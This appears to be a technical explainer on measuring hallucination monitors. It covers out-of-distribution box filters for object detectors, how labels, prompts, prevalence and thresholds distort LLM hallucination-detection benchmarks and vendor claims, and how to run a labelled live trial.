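Lee and colleagues' filter, PLUM, works in three steps:

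1. Before deployment, it runs the detector on training images and averages the features of the boxes in each class.
2. At run time, it takes the features inside each new box and measures how far they are from the nearest class average.
3. It compares that distance with the distances of reference boxes from the training images, and flags the new box if it ranks among the most distant 5%.

The distance is

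d = min (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the box's list of features (2,048 numbers in the main test), μ is a class average, and the minimum runs over all classes. Σ records how much the features normally vary, so a deviation counts for more in a feature that rarely changes. The rank is

rank = (1 + reference boxes at least as distant) / (1 + all reference boxes).

If only one of 999 reference boxes is at least as distant as the new one, the rank is 2/1,000, or 0.002. The giraffe had this rank, while a real horse had 0.92. The filter flags any box ranked below 0.05. In another picture, it wrongly accepted a zebra as a horse.

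PLUM's performance depends heavily on which layer its features come from. On PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, it had an AUC of 0.93 with features from the last general image-processing layers but only 0.65 with features from just before the final classification. The later layers only have to tell the trained classes apart, so they can discard information that distinguishes an untrained class, such as giraffe, from a trained one, such as horse.

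Wu and colleagues used a simpler filter, k-nearest neighbours (KNN), which measures distance to the most similar training examples instead of to class averages.

### What the threshold costs

Researchers usually set the threshold so that the filter keeps 95% of the boxes on familiar objects. They report FPR95, the share of boxes on unfamiliar objects that the filter keeps. A "false positive" here is a false box that the filter keeps, not a correct one that it removes. An FPR95 of 24% means that the filter removes 76% of false boxes and 5% of correct ones.

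Lee and colleagues compared several filters on one detector trained on BDD-100K, using MS COCO photographs as the source of unfamiliar objects. They also grouped the boxes by size and by whether each box touched the edge of the image. SAFE, one of the filters in the table, is a small network trained on the detector's features.

| Filter | False boxes removed | Real boxes lost, overall | Real boxes lost, worst group |
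|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | 19% | 5% | 46.0% |
| KNN | 57% | 5% | 22.7% |
| SAFE | 76% | 5% | 24.1% |
| PLUM | 76% | 5% | 5.8% |

An overall loss of 5% can therefore hide far larger losses in some groups. When Lee and colleagues applied a single threshold on PLUM's distance to all boxes, they lost 36.6% of real boxes in one group and almost none in another. Small boxes and boxes at the edge of the image were the most affected, and a pedestrian who steps into view from the side may well appear in such a box. PLUM avoids most of this problem by ranking each box only against reference boxes of similar size and edge contact.

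Removing 5% of boxes is a lot, even if the removals are spread evenly. Wu and colleagues' detector drew nearly 200,000 boxes on 10,000 driving images, or about 20 per image, so the filter would remove about one box from each. Both teams count every box on a familiar image as real when they set the threshold, so some of the removed boxes would have been wrong anyway.

If 100 of 10,000 boxes were false, the filter would remove 76 of them and 495 real ones at PLUM's rates, so 87% of the removed boxes would be real. The filter would remove more false boxes than real ones only if more than about 6% of all boxes were false.

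The two errors also differ in severity. If the filter keeps a phantom pedestrian, the car may brake for nothing, which is unpleasant and can cause a rear-end collision. If it deletes a real pedestrian, the car may not brake at all. If deleting a real pedestrian is 99 times as harmful as keeping a phantom one, the filter should delete a box only when it is at least 99% likely to be false.

A safer response is to keep the box and change its label to "unknown object". The horse labelled as a pedestrian is still an obstacle, and the system that plans the car's path needs its location. That system would also still receive the location of a real pedestrian flagged by mistake.

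### The separate effects of filtering and retraining

Wu and colleagues' study extends their conference paper on the YOLO family of fast detectors. It reports a 91% reduction in hallucinations on BDD-100K. Most of the reduction comes from retraining the detector rather than from the filter.

The researchers collected about 2,000 pictures of objects that resemble the familiar classes but don't belong to them. They trained the detector for 20 more rounds on these pictures and its original data, teaching it to treat the lookalikes as background. They tested it on 2,000 other photographs chosen to contain no familiar objects, so every box it drew would be a false detection. The table gives the number of boxes and the reduction from the original detector. Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR are detectors with other designs.

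| Detector and training data | Original | KNN filter only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, BDD-100K | 1,367 | 734 (−46%) | 218 (−84%) | 127 (−91%) |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD-100K | 4,210 | 2,115 (−50%) | 636 (−85%) | 374 (−91%) |
| RT-DETR, BDD-100K | 4,365 | 2,660 (−39%) | 1,393 (−68%) | 765 (−82%) |
| YOLOv10, PASCAL-VOC | 1,386 | 617 (−55%) | 457 (−67%) | 194 (−86%) |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 (−47%) | 1,797 (−48%) | 963 (−72%) |
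| RT-DETR, PASCAL-VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 (−32%) | 1,930 (−51%) | 856 (−78%) |

For YOLOv10 on BDD-100K, the filter alone removes just under half of the false boxes. After retraining, it removes only 91 more boxes, which account for 7 points of the 91-percentage-point reduction. The filter helps more on PASCAL-VOC, where it alone works about as well as retraining for Faster R-CNN.

Retraining lowered YOLOv10's mean average precision (mAP), a standard summary of detection accuracy, by about 1 point. A small drop in mAP can accompany a serious loss of real objects. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues made Faster R-CNN discard any box that it scored as more likely to be background than any object. Its mAP on BDD-100K fell only from 26.4% to 25.2%, but the share of real objects it found fell from 71.6% to 63.9%, a loss of about one in nine of the objects it had been finding. It is therefore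 useful for a buyer to know how many pedestrians a detector finds before and after any such change, as well as its mAP.

Wu and colleagues report that the retrained YOLOv10's recall on small and heavily occluded objects stayed largely stable. They say this is probably because the detector detected these objects poorly to begin with.

An operator who finds a particular failure can also retrain the detector on it. Retraining on 64 horse pictures cut false boxes on other horse pictures by more than 60%, and retraining on 200 cut them by more than 80%. But it trains the detector to treat horses as background. The test counts a horse with no box as a success, although on a road, missing a horse may be more dangerous than labelling it as a pedestrian.

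Detectors already ignore most unfamiliar objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured how many unfamiliar objects the detector boxed and the filter then flagged. On average, this was about 14% of objects that resembled the training classes and between 3% and 9% of those least like them. A better filter can't help with objects the detector ignores, because it only checks boxes that the detector has drawn. For laser-based (lidar) detectors, *TRIM* (2026) instead uses the detector's activations over successive frames to raise an alert.

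The 91% figure also excludes mistakes on ordinary roads, such as a badly placed box or a signpost labelled as a pedestrian. On normal BDD-100K images, only 61% of the original Faster R-CNN's boxes were correct. Operators therefore can't apply the 91% figure to all false detections in live driving.

### Familiar objects in tests of unfamiliar ones

The standard tests of these filters use photographs from MS COCO and OpenImages that are supposed to contain no familiar objects, so they count every box as false. Wu and colleagues checked the 1,852 OpenImages photographs with a second detector and found familiar objects in 104. These objects made up 12.75% of the PASCAL-VOC detector's boxes and 13.77% of the BDD-100K detector's. Montoya and colleagues inspected the test images by hand and also found familiar objects, including people and dining tables.

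If one of these photographs contains a car, the detector labels it correctly and the filter rightly keeps the box, but the test records a hallucination that the filter missed. A detector that is better at finding cars gets a worse score. If c is the share of boxes on familiar objects, and the filter keeps 95% of them, then

measured FPR95 = (1 − c) × true FPR95 + c × 95%.

With c at 13.77%, a filter that actually lets through 54% of false boxes would appear to let through 60%. This fits the 5.58-point increase Wu and colleagues measured for BDD-100K. They report a larger increase of 9.85 points for PASCAL-VOC. The formula would produce that increase only if the filter's true FPR95 were about 18%, which is lower than that of any filter they tested. The 104 removed photographs probably also contained some difficult unfamiliar objects.

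Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD-100K test images contain unlabelled, unfamiliar objects. The opposite mistake occurs when the filter correctly flags a box on one of these objects and the test counts it as a lost real object. To stay within the 5% limit, the developer then has to loosen the threshold, which lets more false boxes through in live use too.

Wu and colleagues also recommend reporting results without unusual examples of familiar classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. On PASCAL-VOC, excluding these examples lowered KNN's FPR95 from 53.8% to 44.7%. The lower figure is less useful to an operator, because the excluded birds are real birds. In traffic, the equivalent might be a person in a bulky costume, whom the detector must not miss.

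Contamination makes filters look worse than they are, but differences between the image collections can make them look better. The familiar and unfamiliar objects come from different sets of photographs, so a filter can score well by recognising the style of the set. Lee and colleagues tested for this with boxes that contained no object, and SAFE still separated the BDD-100K images from the others almost perfectly. When they took both the familiar and unfamiliar objects from MS COCO, SAFE's AUC for the PASCAL-VOC detector fell by 0.28, to roughly the level of guessing. PLUM's AUC changed by less than 0.01, though PLUM also showed some sensitivity to image style on OpenImages.

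### Filter time and the camera's frame interval

At 30 frames per second, the detector and filter together have 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Wu and colleagues report that their KNN filter adds 0.30 milliseconds and handles 3,375.9 predictions per second, so the 0.30 milliseconds must be the time per prediction, which appears to mean per box rather than per frame. Checking 20 boxes one after another would take about 6 milliseconds, or 18% of the time available for each frame, which is still fast enough for many systems. Processing the boxes together should take less time. Retraining the detector adds no delay because its structure stays the same.

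Filters that use a second large model are more accurate but too slow to check every frame. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM3, a model that finds objects named in a text prompt. If the detector labels an elephant as a cow, the system prompts SAM3 with "cow" and flags the box if SAM3 finds no cow there. With a detector trained on BDD-100K, this removed about 95% of false boxes at the usual 5% loss, though the test used only 200 driving images. With a similar detector and the full test sets, PLUM removed 63% and 81%.

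| Filter | Time per frame | Share of a 33 ms interval | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN, 20 boxes in turn | 6 ms | 18% | 0.1 m |
| SAM3-O2D2 | about 100 ms | 300% | 1.4 m |
| RONIN, fastest setting | 480 ms | 1,440% | 6.7 m |

RONIN, an earlier method, redraws each object with an image generator and compares the result with the original. Görnhardt and colleagues timed both methods on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, excluding the time the detector itself takes. SAM3 needs 63 milliseconds, nearly two frame intervals, to process the image before it searches for any object. On one A100, the system could check about every third frame.

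A car could act on the detector's boxes immediately and use the slower check to correct labels a few frames later. It would brake for a possible false detection, then release the brakes if the check and later frames showed that the road was clear.

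## Why published reductions differ from test to test

MiniCheck, an entailment checker, scores 77.4% in one public test and at most 62.3% in another. The higher figure comes from *Bespoke MiniCheck*, a page by the checker's developer, Bespoke Labs, and the lower one from a company that sells a rival tool. Gaps this large are common, and much of the difference usually comes from the test. Researchers choose which answers count as wrong, how many wrong answers to include, what the answers are about and where to set the threshold. An advertised reduction in hallucinations depends on the same choices.

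### Labels based on matching words

Before researchers can score a detector, they need to know which answers are wrong. Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many teams use questions that come with short reference answers and have software compare the two. ROUGE-L, a common choice, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

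One common rule labels an answer as hallucinated if its word overlap with the reference answer scores below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "1889". The answer "It opened in 1889" scores 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.4 and passes, but "The Eiffel Tower opened to visitors in 1889" scores only 0.22 and fails. With a one-word reference, every answer of six words or more fails. Wrong answers can also pass. If the reference is "31 March 1889", the answer "31 March 1989" scores 0.67.

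Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much a detector's AUC depends on how the answers are labelled. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer 11,602 questions from three collections and ran six detectors on the answers. They then labelled the answers with ROUGE-L and, separately, with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The detectors' scores stayed the same, so any change in AUC comes from the labels. The table gives the average AUC over the three collections. The last three detectors summarise how the generator's activations vary.

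| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge's labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Entropy, adjusted for length | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

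The choice of labels changes which detector looks best. With ROUGE-L, eRank leads on Llama's answers and Eigenscore on Mistral's. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy leads on both. Semantic entropy also held up best overall when the labels changed from ROUGE-L to the judge's. Its average AUC rose by 0.009 on Llama's answers and fell by 0.070 on Mistral's.

The AUC fell most for perplexity on Mistral's answers to real Google queries, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues call this a 45.9% drop, but they divided by the lower figure. As a share of the original AUC, the drop is 31%. Both percentages understate the loss because guessing already earns 0.5, and perplexity's lead over guessing shrank by about three quarters.

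Answer length explains much of the discrepancy. ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores whether or not they are right, so a detector that only reacts to length will seem to find hallucinations. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama's answers and 0.89 on Mistral's. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the facts. After four repetitions, the AUC on the Google queries rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

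Answer length still helped predict errors under the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. In a test with five example answers in the prompt, Janiak and colleagues used the average length of ten sampled answers as a detector. On Mistral's answers, its AUC was 0.713, second only to semantic entropy (0.732) among the methods compared. On Llama's answers, its AUC was 0.721, below semantic entropy (0.773) and perplexity (0.784).

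Refusals may explain some of answer length's apparent success at detecting hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues count a refusal as a hallucination, and "I'm sorry, but I don't have that information" is much longer than a one-word answer. *CHORD* (2026), which describes another detector, groups refusals with correct answers. The same answers from a cautious generator would therefore have a higher hallucination rate under the first rule than under the second.

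A developer can test for the effect of length by calculating the AUC separately for short and long answers. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports this for four equal groups, with an AUC between 0.955 and 0.980 in each. A detector that relied on length would be very unlikely to score that high in every group. The AUC was lower, at 0.865, for the longest tenth of the outputs, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 31 examples.

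The evidence for trusting the judge over ROUGE-L comes from three human annotators who checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Both methods found 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong. The annotators agreed with 74% of the judge's hallucination labels, but only 40% of ROUGE-L's. One passage of the paper credits ROUGE-L with high precision, which contradicts this result and the paper's abstract. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample. The judge's labels are clearly better, but about a quarter of the hallucinations it reported in this sample were false alarms.

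### The definition in the judge's prompt

A judge also needs a definition of a hallucination, and a small change in that definition can change the result. Suppose the reference answer is "1889" and the model writes, "It opened in 1889 and is about 330 metres tall." The height is true but not in the reference. The judge should flag it if a hallucination is defined as an unsupported statement, but not if it is defined as a false one.

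In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness. They then gave seven LLM judges the same answers with two prompts, one for each definition. The table shows the results of two judges on 300 answers from Mistral-7B. People labeled 147 of these answers correct and 153 hallucinated. Kappa measures agreement with the human labels, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

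| Judge | Prompt looks for | Correct answers flagged | Hallucinated answers missed | Reported hallucination rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Unsupported statements | 144 | 0 | 99% | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | False statements | 40 | 17 | 59% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unsupported statements | 28 | 18 | 54% | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | False statements | 24 | 20 | 52% | 0.71 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers. A vendor who changed prompts between the before and after measurements could report 41% fewer hallucinations without changing any answers. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar results with both prompts, apparently because it applied the first definition less literally.

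The stricter definition suits a chatbot that must keep to a supplied document, but not a test of factual errors in which the reference is only a few words long.

A weak judge can miss most hallucinations even with the right prompt. Llama-3-8B, using the second prompt on the same 300 answers, missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations. The best combination of judge and prompt in the study reached a kappa of 0.78, compared with 0.81 between two people. ROUGE-L had a lower kappa, between 0.35 and 0.47, with thresholds chosen on separate answers. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3.

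Valjakka and colleagues recommend comparing automatic labels with a small set of human labels before relying on them. The human labelers also need to use the intended definition of an error. If they count every unsupported statement as an error, as the automatic judge does, they may agree closely with it even though both are measuring the wrong thing.

### Mistakes in human labels

Human labels contain mistakes too, especially when people compare a summary with a long article. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, looked for such mistakes in two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check each summary against its article. Two new adjudicators then reviewed summaries where at least one model disagreed with the original human label, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

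When both models disagreed with the original label, the adjudicators usually sided with the models, in 15 of 21 cases for QAGS-C and 55 of 63 for SummEval. When only GPT-5 Mini disagreed, they sided with it much less often, in 1 of 12 cases for QAGS-C and 3 of 10 for SummEval.

Correcting the labels on QAGS-C raised Gemini's accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%, although the models' verdicts stayed the same. Gemini's lead grew from less than 2 points to 6. The share of summaries labelled as hallucinated also rose, from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the original annotators had missed more hallucinated summaries than they had wrongly flagged.

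These gains are probably overstated. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, and they may have been swayed by the models' explanations, which they saw before deciding. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the models' own verdicts counted as two of the five votes. Nobody rechecked the summaries on which both models agreed with the original label, so any mistakes shared by all three still counted as correct.

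The two collections also combine their annotators' opinions differently. SummEval counts a summary as hallucinated unless all three experts gave it full marks for consistency. QAGS-C asks three annotators about each sentence and takes the majority view. If only one of three people objects to a summary, it counts as hallucinated in SummEval but not in QAGS-C.

Missing labels cause the same problem in tests of object detectors, where photographs that supposedly contain no familiar objects sometimes contain them. In all these tests, even a perfect monitor would lose points for disagreeing with a wrong label.

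### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers can avoid labelling by planting errors, which means telling a language model to write a false answer and then marking it as false. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on several collections. Its F1 was 99.6% on planted errors and between 66% and 69% on errors that models had made by themselves.

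When Chen and colleagues plotted the texts by similarity, the planted errors formed a separate group, while natural errors were mixed in with the correct answers. A detector can therefore recognise planted errors by how they are written, without checking any facts. The newest version of LettuceDetect also did far better on planted errors than on natural ones. The labels can be wrong too, because a model told to write a false answer sometimes writes a true one, and its supposedly correct answers can contain accidental errors.

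Planted errors are useful for checking that a monitor works at all, but they are a poor guide to how many errors it will remove from a deployed model's answers.

### How rare the errors are

In OpenAI's test of its document-search guardrail, the default judge had a precision of 80.6% at 80% recall. Half of the 300 statements in the test were false, which makes the judge's flags look more reliable than they would be in use.

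These figures are enough to work out the false-positive rate. The judge caught 80% of the 150 false statements, or 120. If those made up 80.6% of its flags, there were about 149 flags in all, and 29 of them were false alarms. That is 29 of 150 acceptable statements, or 19%. The general formula is

f = r × (1 − P) / P × π / (1 − π),

where f is the false-positive rate, r is recall, P is precision and π is the prevalence in the test.

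Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend directly on prevalence, but precision does:

P = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to 1,000 statements at different levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (OpenAI's test) | 400 | 96 | 81% |
| 20% | 160 | 154 | 51% |
| 10% | 80 | 173 | 32% |
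| 4% | 32 | 185 | 15% |
| 1% | 8 | 191 | 4% |

A prevalence of 4% is realistic, since Giga reported 4–5% for its telephone agents before any correction. At that level, about six flags in seven would be wrong. To keep a precision of 81%, the judge would need a false-positive rate of 0.8%, 1/24 of the rate OpenAI measured.

Small differences in precision on a balanced test can also correspond to large differences in false alarms. When OpenAI enlarged the document collection from 3 to 105 megabytes, precision at the same recall fell from 80.6% to 72.2%, while the false-positive rate rose from 19% to 31%. At that higher false-positive rate and 4% prevalence, precision would be about 10%.

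Live results could also be worse because the judge may raise more false alarms. Some of OpenAI's acceptable statements made no checkable claim, so they should have been easy to pass. Answers about company accounts contain many figures, and the judge could wrongly flag any of them.

Researchers often raise the prevalence of errors on purpose, because human labelling is expensive and a random sample might contain very few. Chen and colleagues, for example, chose questions on which a model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, and 35% of the answers in their collection were hallucinated. Raising prevalence uses annotators' time sensibly and does no harm as long as the report gives recall and the false-positive rate separately.

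Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, instead looks best when errors are rare. If 4% of the 1,000 statements contained errors, OpenAI's judge would judge about 81% of them correctly, while a monitor that never raised a flag would be correct on about 96%.

### Subject matter and the choice of threshold

Two tests with the same prevalence can still give different results if their texts differ. The developer of Director-AI, a hallucination checker, ran one detector on 11 collections at a single threshold and measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of correct texts that pass. Balanced accuracy does not depend directly on prevalence, and guessing scores 50%. The detector scored between 59.1%, on long answers to experts' questions, and 89.1%, on the easiest collection. It scored 82.2% on RAGTruth, which several of the document checkers used. A customer who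 saw only that result would expect far too much from the detector on the long answers.

Results for vision-language models show a similar spread. *HALP* (2026) describes probes that predict, before the model writes anything, whether its answer about an image will be wrong. The AUC of one probe ranged from 0.456 to 0.863 across eight types of application. The lowest figure, slightly worse than guessing, was for the application with the most hallucinations, where 46.9% of answers were wrong.

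Subject matter and threshold both affect the results of Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison*, which tests seven commercial tools on PlaceboBench, a collection of 483 answers about medicines. Seven language models each used European Medicines Agency documents to answer 69 questions that health professionals had sent to drug information centres. People then marked every passage that the documents did not support. Blue Guardrails created the benchmark and sells one of the seven tools.

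| Tool or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blue Guardrails | 94.4% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 62.3% |
| RAGAS, with GPT-5.2 as judge | 62.0% |
| Azure, Google and MiniCheck | between 53.6% and 62.0% |
| Flag nothing | about 55% |
| Vectara | 53.6% |
| Flag everything | about 45% |

Blue Guardrails compares the tools with a rule that flags every answer, which would be right about 45% of the time. But if 45% of the answers contain a hallucination, a rule that flags nothing would be right about 55% of the time, which is more often than Vectara's tool. With 483 answers, chance alone could move each tool's accuracy by about 4 points either way, or by more because the answers come from only 69 questions. Vectara's result is therefore indistinguishable from having no monitor, and the best of the six rivals is only about 7 points better than having none.

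How Blue Guardrails chose thresholds may explain part of this poor showing. Vectara, RAGAS and AWS return a score, so the company tried a range of thresholds on the 483 answers and kept the one with the highest F1 for each tool. Choosing a threshold on the test data usually makes a tool look better than it would in use, where an operator has to choose one before seeing the answers. Here it could also have lowered accuracy, since F1 and accuracy are highest at different thresholds.

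Suppose 217 of the 483 answers are hallucinated. A threshold that flags every answer has an F1 of 62% and an accuracy of 45%. A threshold that catches 60% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 35% of the correct answers has an F1 of 59% and an accuracy of 63%. Tuning for F1 would select the first threshold, although no operator would want it. If Blue Guardrails had tuned for accuracy instead, each of these three tools would have scored at least 55%, because a threshold strict enough to flag nothing is right on every correct answer, and 55% of the answers are correct.

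Blue Guardrails tested Azure's service on only 294 answers, 61% of the total, because the service could not accept source texts longer than 55,000 characters. Those answers have shorter sources, which may make them easier to check, and hallucinations may be more or less common among them than in the full set. For a customer with long documents, the length limit probably matters more than the accuracy figure.

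Blue Guardrails' own 94.4% is hard to interpret. The two annotators in Valjakka and colleagues' study agreed on roughly 90% of answers, judging from their kappa and the share they labelled as hallucinated. A tool that matches the labels more often than that may be excellent, or it may apply the same detailed definition as this benchmark's annotators, which competing tools had no chance to learn. A buyer should ask whether the developers used any of these answers while building the tool. The other question is how long a check takes, because the tool is an LLM-based agent, and such agents often make several model calls.

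Guardrails AI's comparison of hallucination checkers also ranks the publisher's own tool first, but only slightly ahead of MiniCheck. Its ProvenanceLLM scored 0.766, MiniCheck 0.752, Azure's checker 0.648 and Vectara's 0.632. The tests differ too much for either table to give a general ranking of the tools.

### Amazon's two advertised figures

AWS's advertised figures for two of its hallucination checkers measure different things. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024) introduced the contextual grounding check, which scores how well a source supports an answer, and claimed that Amazon's guardrails filter "over 75% hallucinated responses" in summarisation and in answers based on retrieved documents. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct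 responses" for the checker that translates answers into formal logic.

| | Contextual grounding check | Automated Reasoning checks |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised figure | Over 75% | Up to 99% |
| Responses it concerns | Hallucinated ones | Correct ones |
| Likely meaning | Recall | Unclear |
| Missing from the announcement | Test data, threshold, prevalence, false-positive rate | Test data, definition of accuracy, share of correct answers approved, typical result |

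The 75% figure is a recall, so it does not measure how many correct answers the check blocks. On 1,000 answers with 100 hallucinations, a filter that removes 75 hallucinations fits the claim whether it also removes 9 correct answers or 400. AWS notes that raising the threshold blocks more responses and uses 0.85 in its example, but does not state which threshold produced the 75%.

The same feature can also block an answer that its source fully supports. In one of AWS's examples, a user asks about transaction charges for a checking account and the model replies with the monthly fee. The fee is in the source, but the reply does not address the question, so the feature blocks it based on a separate relevance score. Blocking it is reasonable, but an operator who counts every blocked response as a caught hallucination would overstate the benefit.

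The 75% figure may not apply to a chatbot. According to AWS, the Classic version of the check supports summarisation, paraphrasing and question answering but not conversation, though the newer Standard version does. The figure dates from 2024, before any test on a current customer's documents and generator, so it can serve only as a starting point.

The 99% "accuracy at detecting correct responses" probably describes how rarely the system approves a wrong answer, although it could also be read as the share of correct answers the system recognises. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the research paper on the system, reports "soundness" of over 99%, meaning that fewer than 1% of all decisions were approvals of a wrong answer. In the same test, the system approved only 15% of the correct answers.

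In the ordinary sense of the word, the system's accuracy was 42%. It withheld approval from 548 wrong answers and approved 169 correct ones, so 717 of its 1,689 decisions were right. AWS's announcement does not link its 99% to this test, and "up to" suggests a best case, so the figure may come from somewhere else. Still, the same test can yield 99%, 42% or 15%, depending on the definition of accuracy.

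The paper's use of "false positive" can also mislead readers who compare its results with those of other monitors. The researchers claim a near-zero false-positive rate in identifying valid answers, where a false positive is a wrong answer that the system approves. For most monitors, a false positive is a correct answer that the monitor flags, and by that definition the rate in their test was 85%.

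### Questions to ask about a claimed reduction

A vendor can help buyers most by supplying a table of four counts: hallucinated answers flagged, hallucinated answers not flagged, correct answers flagged and correct answers not flagged. A buyer can use these to calculate recall, precision, the false-positive rate, accuracy and coverage, and then recalculate precision for a different prevalence of hallucinations. The following questions help check whether the counts mean what they seem to mean.

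1. **What did the test count as a hallucination?** The answer should cover true statements that are missing from the source, refusals, and whether a long response with one error counts once or in proportion to its claims.
2. **Who or what labelled the answers?** If a model did, ask for its prompt and its agreement with people on the same kind of text. A checker trained on the same data as the monitor, like the one used to evaluate LettucePrevent, may miss the same errors.
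3. **Where did the wrong answers come from?** Natural errors by the model the buyer plans to use are the best evidence. Errors that another model wrote on request are the weakest.
4. **How common were errors in the test, and how common are they in the buyer's application?** A precision figure without a prevalence is almost useless.
5. **Who chose the threshold, and on which answers?** It should come from separate data, and the vendor should report the reduction and the false alarms at that one threshold.
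6. **Which requests did the test leave out?** Long documents, failed checks and timeouts all matter, because live users will produce them.
7. **What happened to the correct answers?** A fall in the number of errors may only mean that the system answered fewer questions or wrote less.
8. **What was the comparison?** The baseline should be the best simple alternative. For image descriptions, greedy decoding alone did better than a method that had seemed to reduce hallucinations when researchers compared it with random sampling. For a detector, it is worth asking how well answer length would do.
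9. **Did the same run produce the reduction and the delay?** A vendor can measure accuracy with a slow setting and speed with a fast one, and no customer can have both at once.
10. **Who ran the test, and can the buyer repeat it?** A vendor's own test can be perfectly sound, but the buyer needs the answers, labels and settings to check it.

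## How to measure a monitor's effect on live traffic

An operator can measure a monitor's effect by running the same real requests with the monitor off and on, and having people label the answers. Detecting a drop in errors from 5% of answers to 2.5% takes between about 320 and 1,800 labelled answers, depending on the study design.

### The trial in order

1. Write down what counts as an error, including borderline cases such as refusals, and which unit to count. Answers are the natural unit for a monitor that withholds whole answers, claims for one that corrects single statements, and tokens for one that highlights words.
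2. Draw a random sample of real requests from the logs, covering at least a full week. Save the retrieved documents and tool results with each request, so that both runs use the same ones.
3. Split the sample by user. Choose the threshold on one part, and leave the other part alone until the threshold is fixed.
4. Run the test requests with the monitor off and on, with the same generator, settings and hardware. Log the original answer even when the system withholds it.
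5. Remove warnings and other traces of the monitor, shuffle the answers, and have two people label each one without knowing which run it came from. A third person settles disagreements.
6. Report the residual rate, coverage, usefulness and delay together, all at the same threshold.

If the monitor only withholds answers, the "on" and "off" conditions can use the same stored answers, and people need to label each one only once. If it rewrites answers, people need to label both versions. A monitor that intervenes during generation needs a separate run, and if the generator samples its tokens, its answers will differ between runs even without the monitor. Running the "off" condition twice shows how much the error rate varies by chance.

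Two labellers are worth the expense because it is often debatable whether something is a hallucination. Atasoy and colleagues had two people independently relabel disputed news summaries, and the two labellers agreed on 88% of cases in one collection and 83% in the other.

Usefulness is the share of all requests that receive a correct answer to the question asked. It falls when the system withholds a good answer or when a rewrite makes an answer too vague to help. Coverage does not measure the loss from vague rewrites.

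### What to compare the monitor with

Switching the monitor off is the obvious baseline, but four other conditions test whether something simpler would work as well.

| Condition | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no monitor | The gain comes from less random generation |
| Withholding the same number of answers at random | Users see fewer errors only because they see fewer answers |
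| Shorter answers, no monitor | The gain comes from saying less |
| A prompt that tells the generator to be cautious, no monitor | A sentence of instructions would do the same job |

Random withholding needs no extra labels, because the operator can calculate its expected result from the unmonitored answers. For the third condition, the operator can prompt the model for answers as short as the monitored system's. If the monitor only withholds answers, a better comparison is to withhold the same number of answers, starting with the longest, which also needs no extra labels.

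A system's prompt can account for much of the performance measured with a monitor running. In NVIDIA's test of checks on a company chatbot, the system caught 75% of policy violations with only written instructions and a knowledge base, and 98.9% with all three checks, a gain of about 24 percentage points. The test covered unsafe and off-topic requests, but the prompt could easily matter as much for hallucinations.

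Greedy decoding can improve usefulness as well as accuracy. Bendre and colleagues scored three vision-language models on LLaVA-Bench, which rates the quality of answers about images. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding raised the models' scores from 56.1 to 62.1, from 73.9 to 83.6 and from 76.3 to 79.3.

### How many answers to label

Suppose the operator expects errors to fall from 5% of answers to 2.5%. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power means an 80% chance of detecting the expected fall. If the two arms use different requests, each needs

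n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Here n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0244) / 0.000625, or about 900 answers in each arm. Smaller improvements cost far more to detect. A fall from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 answers in each arm.

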